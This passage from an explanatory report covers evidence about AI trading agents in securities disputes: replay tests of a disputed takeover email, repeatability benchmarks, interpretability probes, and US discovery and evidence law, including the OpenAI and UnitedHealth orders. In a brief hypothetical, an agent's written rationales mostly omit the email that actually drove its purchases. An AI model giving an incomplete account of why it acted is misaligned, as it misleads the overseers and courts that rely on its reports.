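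In the best-known results, which Ren and colleagues repeat, frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable, while small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. Repeatability here is the share of cases in which every run reached the same decision. The description of small models fits Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 94% to 100%, but not GPT-OSS 20B, which scored 62% to 86%.

In September 2026, Khatchadourian published a correction that excluded the portfolio task from current evidence because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The 50%, 96% and 20% figures all came from that task. The other two tasks provide 2,957 runs, and the table shows the results for agents that used tools.

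| Model | Runs per case | Same decision every time, suspicious transactions | Same decision every time, data errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (run locally) | 8 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (run locally) | 8 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (hosted) | 3 | 68% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted) | 3 | 68% | No result |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (hosted) | 3 | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 (hosted) | 3 | 72% | 64% |

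The local models were run eight times and the hosted models only three, which gave the local models more chances to produce inconsistent answers, so the table probably understates their advantage. But the settings also differed. Khatchadourian (2026) discloses in *DFAH-Bench* that requests to the Claude models omitted the intended temperature of zero, although the logs recorded it as zero. A trading firm could easily make the same mistake, so its archive should store the request its software actually sent, not only the intended settings.

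The correction also withdraws the suggestion that firms must choose between repeatable and accurate models. Qwen answered "investigate" for 76% of the suspicious transactions, and a model that often gives the same answer can be very consistent. Repeatability helps a reviewer reproduce a decision but is no evidence that the decision was right.

*DFAH-Bench* also tested newer models in July 2026, running GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases from the same two tasks. On average, about 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the most common decision for their case. This standard is easier than the table's, because a case with two matching runs out of three counts as 67% agreement instead of a failure.

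The models were much less consistent in how they reached those decisions. Only 52% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 45% of Claude Sonnet 5's matched the most common sequence of tool calls, including the inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated the problem in all three runs, using the same four tools in the same order. But it worded its search of past fixes differently, so one run found nothing and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. Similarly, an agent re-run on a disputed trade could buy in two runs but read the crucial email in only one of them.

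Khatchadourian also shows that records can match across runs and still be incomplete. In a separate test of 48 runs, deleting the first tool call from every record left agreement between runs at 100%. A check for missing tool names caught only half of the deletions. Comparing the records with a separate log, kept by the software that ran the tools, caught all of them.

None of these agents traded shares, and all the cases were synthetic. Before a dispute arises, a firm should therefore measure how often its own agent reaches the same decision when re-run.

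### Running a replay test

A replay test compares how often the agent makes the disputed trade with and without one input. The firm can run it in six steps.

1. **Restore the version.** Load the archived version and check its hashes. Use a closed system with no connection to a broker, so that a replayed order can't reach the market. Replay several undisputed orders as well. If the restored agent almost never places them, something is probably missing.
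2. **Freeze the inputs.** Give the agent the documents, memory, holdings, cash and prices it had at the time, and set its clock to the original date. If it makes a search that the original run didn't, answer from a dated copy of the data. If no such copy exists, count the run as unresolved.
3. **Write down the plan.** Decide how many runs to make, what counts as the same trade and which inputs to remove. Otherwise staff could keep testing until they get a result they like.
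4. **Run the unchanged decision many times.** Use the original temperature, with a new seed and a new session for each run.
5. **Remove the disputed input and repeat.** Alternate these runs with the unchanged ones, so that any change on the server affects both groups.
6. **Compare the orders.** Count the orders that would have left the firm's software, because a different answer from the model doesn't always change the order.

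*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) illustrates the last point. In the trading system it describes, one market score is an equally weighted average of a formula's score and a language model's score. The model's score can change without changing the final decision. The paper warns that finding no change in one situation does not rule out a change in others.

Information can remain in the agent's memory or in other documents after the firm removes an input. On Day 1 of the fictional Nvidia trade, the agent stored a belief based on the altered headline. If a reviewer deletes the headline but leaves the belief in memory, the replayed agent will probably still buy on Day 5, and the headline will seem to have had no effect on the trade. The same problem can occur when two independent documents contain the same information. If a chat message also mentioned the takeover bid, removing only the email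 might change nothing, so the firm should also test removing both.

The firm has a similar choice to make about earlier trades. To find out why the agent placed the Day 5 order, the firm should keep the holdings as they were that morning, including the 2,000 shares from Day 3. To measure the headline's total cost, it should replay everything from Day 1, because the agent might not have bought the Day 3 shares without the headline.

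An agent may have read dozens of documents before a trade, and testing the effect of each one separately creates false alarms. If 40 documents had no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about two of them. It is better to test groups of inputs first. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) does this with a model that predicts investors' decisions. It removes the investor's profile, long-term trading history, recent behaviour, portfolio and market information in turn, and measures how much each removal changes the prediction. It treats this effect separately from whether people find the model's explanation plausible.

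If a vendor has retired the original model, a newer one is a poor substitute because it may have learned about the takeover in training. Telling it to ignore that knowledge may not work. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk, even when instructed to ignore later knowledge.

### The disputed email

Suppose the food-company firm runs each version of the decision 100 times. As a control, it also removes an unrelated email to see how much that changes the results.

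| What the agent receives | Purchases in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything it had before the order | 62 |
| Everything except the disputed email | 11 |
| Everything except an unrelated email | 60 |

Removing the disputed email cuts purchases by 51 percentage points. Another 200 runs would give a slightly different figure, so the firm should also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference about 95% of the time:

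difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that end in a purchase, and n is the number of runs in each group. With shares of 0.62 and 0.11 and 100 runs in each group, the interval for the difference is about 40 to 62 points. For the unrelated email, the difference is 2 points, with an interval of about −11.5 to 15.5. The disputed email clearly affects how often runs end in a purchase, but the test finds no clear effect from the unrelated email.

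A hundred runs in each group are enough to detect an effect this large but not a small one. When the agent buys about half the time, the interval extends 14 points on either side of the measured difference. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 770 runs in each group.

Deleting a whole email also removes its sender, tone and other content, so the firm can run a third version that replaces only the sentence about the takeover with a neutral one of similar length. If purchases again fall to about 11 in 100, the takeover sentence accounts for most of the effect. If they stay near 62, something else in the email influenced the agent.

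The same runs also test the agent's written reasons. If only 6 of the 62 rationales mention the takeover or the email, the agent usually omits an important influence in this situation. This finding is much more relevant to the dispute than an average from 15 other models answering questions about politics.

### Why the test can't prove the cause of one trade

The replay shows that the email strongly influences how this model version behaves with these inputs. It doesn't prove that the email caused the original purchase, because the agent also bought in 11 of 100 runs without the email and might have bought anyway in the original run.

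The results limit that possibility. If 100 sets of random choices were each used once with the email and once without it, the agent would buy in 62 of the runs with the email. At most 11 of those 62 sets would also lead to a purchase without it, so the purchase would depend on the email in at least 51 of them, or 82%. Allowing for chance variation in the two counts lowers this minimum to about 68%.

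The firm would learn much less from a weaker result. If the agent bought in 62 runs with the email and 50 without it, the email could have made the difference in anywhere from 19% to 81% of the purchases. The firm could say that the email makes purchases more likely, but it would have little idea whether the email made the difference in this one.

Even the 82% describes a large group of similar runs, and it assumes that the replay matches the original conditions. If the firm didn't save a chat message that the agent read, the true figures could be quite different. Saving the original seed doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing the email changes the probability of every word that follows. Running the same seed without the email therefore produces one possible alternative, which may not be what would have happened.

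Replaying the model also can't show whether anyone who approved the order had read the email too, or would have refused the order if they had.

### Looking inside the model

A firm that holds the model's weights can also examine its internal activity, the numbers it calculates between reading the inputs and choosing a word. This kind of analysis, called interpretability, could help with the food-company trade because it does not depend on what the agent wrote. If activity linked to takeovers rose sharply just before the agent chose "buy", the firm would have reason to doubt a rationale that mentioned only earnings.

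One method is to train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a subject from the model's internal activity. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many features that researchers try to match with concepts. Ren and colleagues survey several uses of such interpretability tools in finance. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* links a model's internal activity to concepts such as risk aversion, then strengthens or weakens those concepts to change the model's behaviour. Other studies use the tools to examine earnings forecasts, examples of trades and which companies a model treats as similar.

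A probe may find that the model represented the takeover bid, but a model can represent a fact without using it. To test whether the model used it, the firm could leave the email in place, suppress the takeover feature and run the decision another 100 times. A fall in purchases from 62 to about 11 would suggest that the email influenced the decision mainly through that feature. Suppressing the feature might also disrupt other parts of the model, so the firm should check that the agent still makes normal decisions about unrelated companies.

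So far, re-running an archived model is a research method and not a reliable way to explain a past order. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, probes could detect when someone had manipulated the presentation of market data, but that alone did not identify which of the resulting prices were harmful. Ren and colleagues also found that many interpretability studies score a model's outputs without keeping records of individual decisions. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) still treats it as a research question whether a trading agent's internal activity shows measurable signs of failure.

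Customers generally can't use these methods on hosted models, because they can't see the models' internal activity. Vendors could examine it themselves, but they have reasons to be cautious about sharing the details. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has said information about its models' architectures carries a high risk of leaking.

For now, a firm with a disputed trade should run the replay test first, because it doesn't require a theory of how the model works inside. If the firm holds the weights, it should also save the model's internal activity from a few of the replayed purchases, or at least keep what it needs to reproduce that activity. Better tools may arrive before the dispute ends, and the firm could then use them on the same archived version.

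## Producing the archive in a lawsuit and what it can prove

Suppose the food company's shares rise by $15 after the takeover bid, and the trading firm makes a $30,000 profit on the 2,000 shares its agent bought. An investor who sold shares in the food company on the day of the purchase sues the firm in US federal court for insider trading. The firm has the model version and the decision record, and its own replay suggests that the email about the bid made the purchase much more likely. The firm needs to know what it must keep, what it must show the investor, and what either side can use at trial.

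### When the duty to preserve begins

A firm must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter from the investor's lawyer or an SEC inquiry would trigger this duty. An internal review that found the email would probably trigger it too, because regulators routinely examine trades made just before a takeover.

The firm then issues a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that the lawsuit may need. A traditional hold is a memo asking employees to keep their emails and files, but software deletes many of an agent's records on a schedule. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to write holds that tell staff how to pause automatic deletion, and to build systems that can pause it for one user, region or product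 line. For the food-company trade, the firm would need to:

- copy the agent's memory before the agent trades again, or stop it from overwriting old entries;
- suspend scheduled deletion of prompts, outputs, tool responses and staff chat messages;
- keep the model version in working order, with the software and type of chip it ran on;
- ask any outside vendor in writing to keep its logs and the model.

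The investor may wait a long time to see these records. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, discovery in a private securities fraud case normally stops while the court considers a motion to dismiss, although the parties must preserve evidence meanwhile. To survive that motion, the investor must state facts that support a strong inference of scienter, which is hard for an outsider who knows only that someone bought shares before a bid. The SEC, by contrast, can subpoena records during an investigation.

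### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI shows how much data a court may order a company to keep. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. She soon refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights.

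The broad order lasted less than five months. On 9 October, the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to preserve data from certain accounts. Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts may order broad preservation at first and narrow the duty once a company can document the costs and privacy problems.

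The order covered the text ChatGPT produced but did not require OpenAI to keep the weights of every model that had produced it. The same reasoning could support an order to preserve a trading agent's weights if they were relevant and about to be lost, but the OpenAI order does not create a general duty to archive models.

### Sanctions for lost evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the firm can restore missing memory entries from a backup, for example, the rule doesn't apply.

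If the loss harms the investor's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as making the firm pay for further discovery or letting the jury hear about the loss. More severe sanctions require a finding that the firm intended to deprive the investor of the evidence. The court may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the firm, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the firm without a trial.

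| What happens to the food-company records | Probable treatment under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The firm deletes an old prompt on its normal schedule, a year before anyone expects a dispute | No sanction, though other record-keeping rules may apply |
| Automatic clean-up erases the agent's memory two weeks after the investor's letter arrives | Measures to repair any harm, but no presumption against the firm without proof of intent |
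| An employee reads the letter and deletes the prompt to hide it | The most severe sanctions are possible |
| A vendor retires the hosted model after giving notice, and the firm makes no replays first | Uncertain, because the firm never held the weights but could have run the model in time |

The court can also sanction a party under Rule 37(b) for disobeying a discovery order, even without proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

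Disputes over missing data can outlast the original preservation order. In July 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI moved for sanctions, alleging that the company had misrepresented its ability to search its training data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A lawyer for eight of the newspapers accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI has said it limits the sharing of logs to protect users' privacy. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, so the publishers' claims remain allegations.

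### What the investor can request

Under Rule 34, the investor can ask the firm to produce electronic information, or to let the investor "inspect, copy, test, or sample" it. The word "test" gives the investor a basis for asking to run the agent as well as read about it. The firm normally has 30 days to respond and must state any objections specifically.

The rule covers only what is in the firm's possession, custody or control. A firm that uses a hosted model can hand over its prompts and logs but usually not the vendor's weights. The investor could subpoena the vendor, which would probably object that the weights are a trade secret. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) notes that contracts with AI vendors may affect what a company can access or produce.

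Rule 26 requires the evidence to be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The court considers the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

The ruling on this request could depend on the amount in dispute. Section 20A of the Securities Exchange Act lets people who traded at about the same time sue an insider trader, but limits their combined damages to the profit gained or loss avoided, which here is at most $30,000. A judge might let the investor see the decision record but refuse a $200,000 inspection of the whole trading system. If the agent had bought 200,000 shares, the possible damages would be $3 million and the same inspection would be easier to justify.

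A precise request is also much easier to defend than a broad one. The firm can answer a request for "the model version and inputs behind the 2,000-share order, any approval, and the agent's other orders in that stock during the previous month" by looking up one identifier. A request for "all models since 2022" would expose unrelated strategies and might produce thousands of irrelevant files.

In the OpenAI copyright case, the court refused one request for AI records and granted part of another. In September 2025, it refused OpenAI's request for prompts and outputs from The New York Times's internal AI tool. It found them irrelevant to the main copyright issues and said that, even if they were relevant, having lawyers review tens of thousands of entries would be disproportionate. ChatGPT's outputs were much more relevant to the dispute. The publishers requested a sample of 120 million conversations,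 and OpenAI offered 20 million with private information removed. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld her decision, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she postponed a decision on sanctions. The logs from before the filter matter because later ones may not show how the earlier system behaved. Similarly, a trading agent's logs from July may reveal little about how it traded in March under a different prompt. But these production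 orders also covered outputs and did not require OpenAI to hand over weights.

### The UnitedHealth order

A health insurance lawsuit is closer to a dispute over a trading model because it concerns how a company used an algorithm to make decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes claims that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny medical coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements.

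Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories. The plaintiffs could seek information on how the algorithm worked, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) adds that UnitedHealth also had to identify people involved in the design. The judge did not decide whether the coverage denials were unlawful.

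For a trading firm, the equivalent evidence would include design documents, test results, instructions to developers and messages about why the firm let the agent trade without approval. Discovery may therefore extend well beyond the archive of model versions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* treats the order as a sign that courts may require companies to disclose how such tools work internally. That doesn't establish a right to copy a model's weights, because a company can disclose how a tool works through documents, testimony or a supervised test.

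UnitedHealth said it couldn't meet the order's original deadline of 30 March, so the judge gave it until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents spanning almost ten years (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The case was still in progress in September, when the court extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert disclosures to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

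### Protecting secrets and running the replay

A firm that has to disclose valuable information can ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c). The order might let the investor's outside lawyers and experts see the agent's prompt but forbid them from showing it to the investor, who could be a competitor. Supervised inspection of the model's weights is usually safer than handing over a copy. The firm provides a computer with no internet connection, and the investor's expert runs agreed tests on it without removing the model.

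The firm shouldn't be able to alter the expert's work, even by accident. In the OpenAI case, the publishers' experts searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the publishers' lawyers wrote that OpenAI engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI disputed this and blamed a change the publishers had requested. A replay should save its results immediately to a second location that the firm's opponent controls.

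Both experts should agree on the test plan in advance. If they disagree about which inputs to remove, they can run both versions of the test. If they still disagree about the results, the judge can appoint a neutral expert.

The firm may also run private replays for its lawyers. The work-product rule generally protects tests that a party makes to prepare for a lawsuit, so the investor may never see them. But the firm must disclose the results if its expert considers them in forming an opinion for trial. The protection usually doesn't cover routine replays run before anyone expected a lawsuit, so an opponent may eventually read the results of a firm's monthly tests of its agent.

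### Using the records at trial

The firm first has to show that the archived records are what it claims they are. Under Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a reliable electronic process produced a record, or that a copy matches the original. Comparing hashes is a standard way to show the match. Certification can spare the firm from calling an engineer as a witness, but it does not prove that the record's contents are true.

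For instance, the investor might use the agent's stated reason to show what the person who approved the trade had read. The firm might use the same text to prove that strong earnings caused the purchase. A judge has much more reason to doubt the second use, because written reasons can omit what influenced a decision.

The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating another person's out-of-court statement to prove that it was true. An AI system is not a person, so the rule doesn't clearly apply to its output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rules to AI statements. Courts would then exclude some of these statements and admit others, much as they do with statements by people under the existing rules.

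An expert witness will usually present the replay, so Rule 702 applies. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably. Matching hashes and replays of undisputed orders would help meet this standard. The case for admitting the testimony would be much weaker if the expert couldn't say which prompt the agent used.

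It is less clear what happens when no expert explains the AI's output. Suppose the firm's office manager asks the archived model why it bought the shares and wants to read the answer to the jury. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same opinion from an expert would have had to meet them. Law360 reports that the proposal exempted basic scientific instruments.

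The proposal has stalled. According to Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and some doubted that courts needed a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the committee chaired by Judge Jesse Furman revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The revised text covers "artificial intelligence" rather than "machine-generated" evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, allows other proof in exceptional circumstances, and requires notice to the other side.

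In June, the judiciary's Standing Committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if officials revive the rule, it could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

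Rule 707 would probably have little effect on a well-prepared replay, which already needs an expert. It would matter more to the office manager. Until there is a specific rule, a judge could still exclude the model's answer as irrelevant or misleading, but the outcome is less predictable.

### Possessing inside information and using it

US courts disagree about whether trading "on the basis of" MNPI means using the information or only knowingly possessing it. Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, trace the split to three cases from the 1990s:

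- In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, accepted knowing possession.
- In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit required use, but allowed a strong inference of use if an insider traded while possessing the information. The insider can try to rebut it.
- In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit required use in a criminal case and rejected the inference, so prosecutors had to prove use themselves.

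The SEC tried to settle the question in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, under which a person trades on the basis of MNPI if they are "aware" of it when they trade. But the Eleventh Circuit applied the use test again in 2016, and the Supreme Court has never resolved the split. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, which Axelrod and Engelmyer think could lead more courts to require use.

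A replay is most valuable where the law requires proof of use. If the food-company replay matches the original conditions, at least 68% of comparable purchases depended on the email, even after allowing for chance. This is strong evidence for a civil plaintiff, who has to show that use is more likely than not, but a prosecutor would need more than this figure to prove use beyond reasonable doubt.

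The same test could help an innocent firm. If the agent bought in 62 of 100 runs with the email and 60 of 100 without it, the firm could use the result to rebut the inference from *Adler*. The investor's expert would rightly reply that 100 runs in each group could miss a modest effect.

The rule on who must prove use could decide a close case. If the agent bought 62 times with the email and 50 times without it, the replay can't show whether the email probably made the difference. The firm might not be able to rebut the inference of use under *Adler* with that replay, and the prosecutor would have trouble proving use with it under *Smith*.

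Where knowing possession is enough for liability, the replay matters much less. A firm that knowingly possessed the information could be liable even if the agent would have bought without the email. Records of when the email arrived, which people read it and what they knew about the trade are more important. The replay might still help a court decide on a penalty, or help the firm find and fix the problem.

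### Whose knowledge counts

An entry showing that an agent opened an email doesn't establish whether the firm knew about the takeover. Insider trading cases also require scienter, and Skadden found no reported case about insider trading by or through an AI model. A court may attribute to the firm the knowledge of staff acting within their responsibilities, particularly those who choose the agent's data, approve its use or supervise its trades, but a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything its employees know.

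If the employee who mentioned the bid didn't know that an agent could read the email, the firm could argue that nobody connected with the trade knew about the bid. But that argument would fail if an engineer had knowingly given the agent access to confidential emails about takeovers, or had avoided finding out what the mailbox contained. The archive can therefore provide evidence of scienter even if the model has no intent of its own. For example, if a test in March showed that the agent traded on confidential emails and the firm left it connected to the mailbox until June, the dated test result could support a finding of recklessness.

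Rule 10b5-1 gives firms a defence if the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the inside information and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. It is unclear how this applies when an AI agent decides alone. The individual might be the approver, the head of the trading desk or the person who wrote the prompt, or there might be none. An approval record helps because it identifies one person and shows what they saw. It could also hurt the firm if it shows that the takeover email was on the approver's screen.

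*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is a leading case on whose knowledge counts when software trades. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange disrupted its supply of orders. The market maker B2C2's trading software used a preset fallback price and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

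Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. Because the software always did what it was programmed to do, the majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had not set the price to exploit a known mistake, so B2C2 won on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

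The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which can make different decisions on identical inputs and find information its programmer never saw. The trial judge in *Quoine* left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. The case concerns mistakes in contracts and does not bind US courts, but it shows why a version record should identify who wrote and approved each prompt, and when. Under Mance's approach, the price and other facts available at the time of the trade would be more important evidence.

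### Bathaee's argument about opaque models

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that AI could defeat legal tests of intent, which assume that evidence can show what someone meant to happen or why they acted. An opaque model can make a harmful trade that its developers neither wanted nor foresaw, for reasons nobody can determine. If the law requires proof of intent, the firm may escape liability even though it chose to let the model trade.

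Bathaee opposed making firms strictly liable for everything their AI does, partly because small companies might not be able to afford the risk. He preferred a sliding scale. If a transparent model merely advises a person, courts would apply the usual tests of intent. As the model becomes more opaque and people supervise it less, courts would relax those tests and consider whether the firm was careless in deploying it.

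A model can still be useful as evidence without being fully understood. Bathaee himself distinguished "strong" black boxes, whose decisions nobody can analyse even afterwards, from "weak" ones, whose inputs tests can roughly rank by importance. An archived agent that the firm can replay is closer to a weak black box. The food-company test can show that the email mattered without explaining every calculation.

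But the replay doesn't show that anyone intended the trade. Skadden proposes examining the people and procedures around the model instead. This works well if an engineer knowingly gave the agent restricted data, but badly if several careful people each made a reasonable decision and the agent combined the results in a way none of them expected.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer another reply in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should judge the people and companies that use AI by objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care, so that they can't avoid a duty by giving the work to software. This would close much of the gap, but a court can't remove the scienter requirement from the main securities fraud rule. Lawmakers would have to change the rule, or regulators rely on other duties.

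Some of those duties already exist. US brokers and investment advisers must have reasonable policies to prevent misuse of MNPI, and the SEC can bring a case over poor policies even if nobody made an unlawful trade. Bathaee's objection is therefore most serious for private investors, who must plead a strong inference of scienter before they can see the archive.

Many disputes over AI trading don't depend on why the model made a trade. *Tyndaris v VWM*, an English High Court case, concerned an AI system called K1, which the investment manager Tyndaris used to trade for VWM, an investor's company. K1 analysed news and social media to predict US stock market movements. VWM stopped the trading after losses that included more than $20 million in one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated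 what K1 could do.

The case produced a 2020 ruling on security for legal costs but no judgment on whether K1 worked as promised. Experts could use an archive to investigate that question by comparing the version that Tyndaris tested with the version that traded, and by checking whether its simulated profits came from data that would have been available at the time. VWM's misrepresentation claim depended on the accuracy of statements people had made about K1, so its lawyers would not have needed to find intent in the system.

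### Objections to keeping an archive

The most familiar objection is that an archive exposes trade secrets. Trading firms raised it against the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Regulation Automated Trading*, first proposed in 2015. The proposal would have required certain traders to preserve their source code and make it available to the agency and the Justice Department without a subpoena. Critics, including commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, warned that this removed an important legal protection and that a leak from the government could destroy the code's value. In 2016, the agency revised the proposal so that the commission would have to approve access, but it could still have obtained code without a subpoena. The agency withdrew the plan in 2020.

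That dispute was mainly about the government's access to code, and a private archive gives the government no new right to inspect it. In a lawsuit, the firm can ask for a protective order and supervised inspection. Giancarlo's concern about leaks still applies to the firm's own systems, because an archive gathers many secrets in one place. The firm should encrypt the archive and store the decryption keys separately.

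Storing the archive may cost only a few dollars a month, but the lawyers and experts who review it cost far more. An agent that places 20,000 orders a day creates about 15 million decision records in three years. If a lawsuit concerns 40 of those orders, staff can find them in a well-organised archive by stock, date and version. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes 20 hours. If the records are scattered across email, chat and several vendors' systems, finding the orders may take longer than reviewing them. A small firm can start by saving the inputs, prompts and order records, and add a full replay system only if the agent trades enough to justify it.

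Firms also worry, with some reason, that an archive will give their opponents evidence. If the food-company agent traded because of the email, the archive could turn a weak case against the firm into a strong one. A firm that doesn't yet expect a dispute may delete records on a regular schedule unless another rule requires it to keep them. But the broker will still have a record of the purchase, and the email may survive in someone else's mailbox. Without the archive, the firm could lose its best way of showing that the agent would have bought anyway. Keeping records only for trades that look innocent would be worse, because a court might see the gaps as deliberate.

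Axelrod and Engelmyer raise a problem that better records could make worse. A trader who receives a tip could ask an AI system about the stock, get a persuasive case for buying, and later present it as the reason for the trade. Under the use test, this might create reasonable doubt. The analysis would be genuine, and a replay might confirm that the AI recommended buying without knowing about the tip. But the replay would not show why the trader bought.

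The firm therefore needs records of the trader's behaviour as well as the model's. Time-stamped messages can show whether the tip came before the question. The saved prompt can show whether the trader asked "Should I buy this stock?" or "Give me the strongest case for buying this stock." An expert could run each prompt 100 times. If the neutral one produced 30 buy recommendations and the leading one 95, the trader's wording would explain much of the model's apparent support for the trade.

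The trader's other questions to the AI, and how the trader acted on the answers, are also relevant. If the AI had recommended 25 stocks that year and the trader bought only the one connected to the tip, at ten times the usual size, the recommendation would poorly explain the purchase. The archive won't expose every false defence, because a careful trader might ask neutral questions and regularly follow the answers. Where knowingly possessing inside information while trading is enough for liability, the AI analysis would do little to help a trader if the government can show they knew about the takeover.
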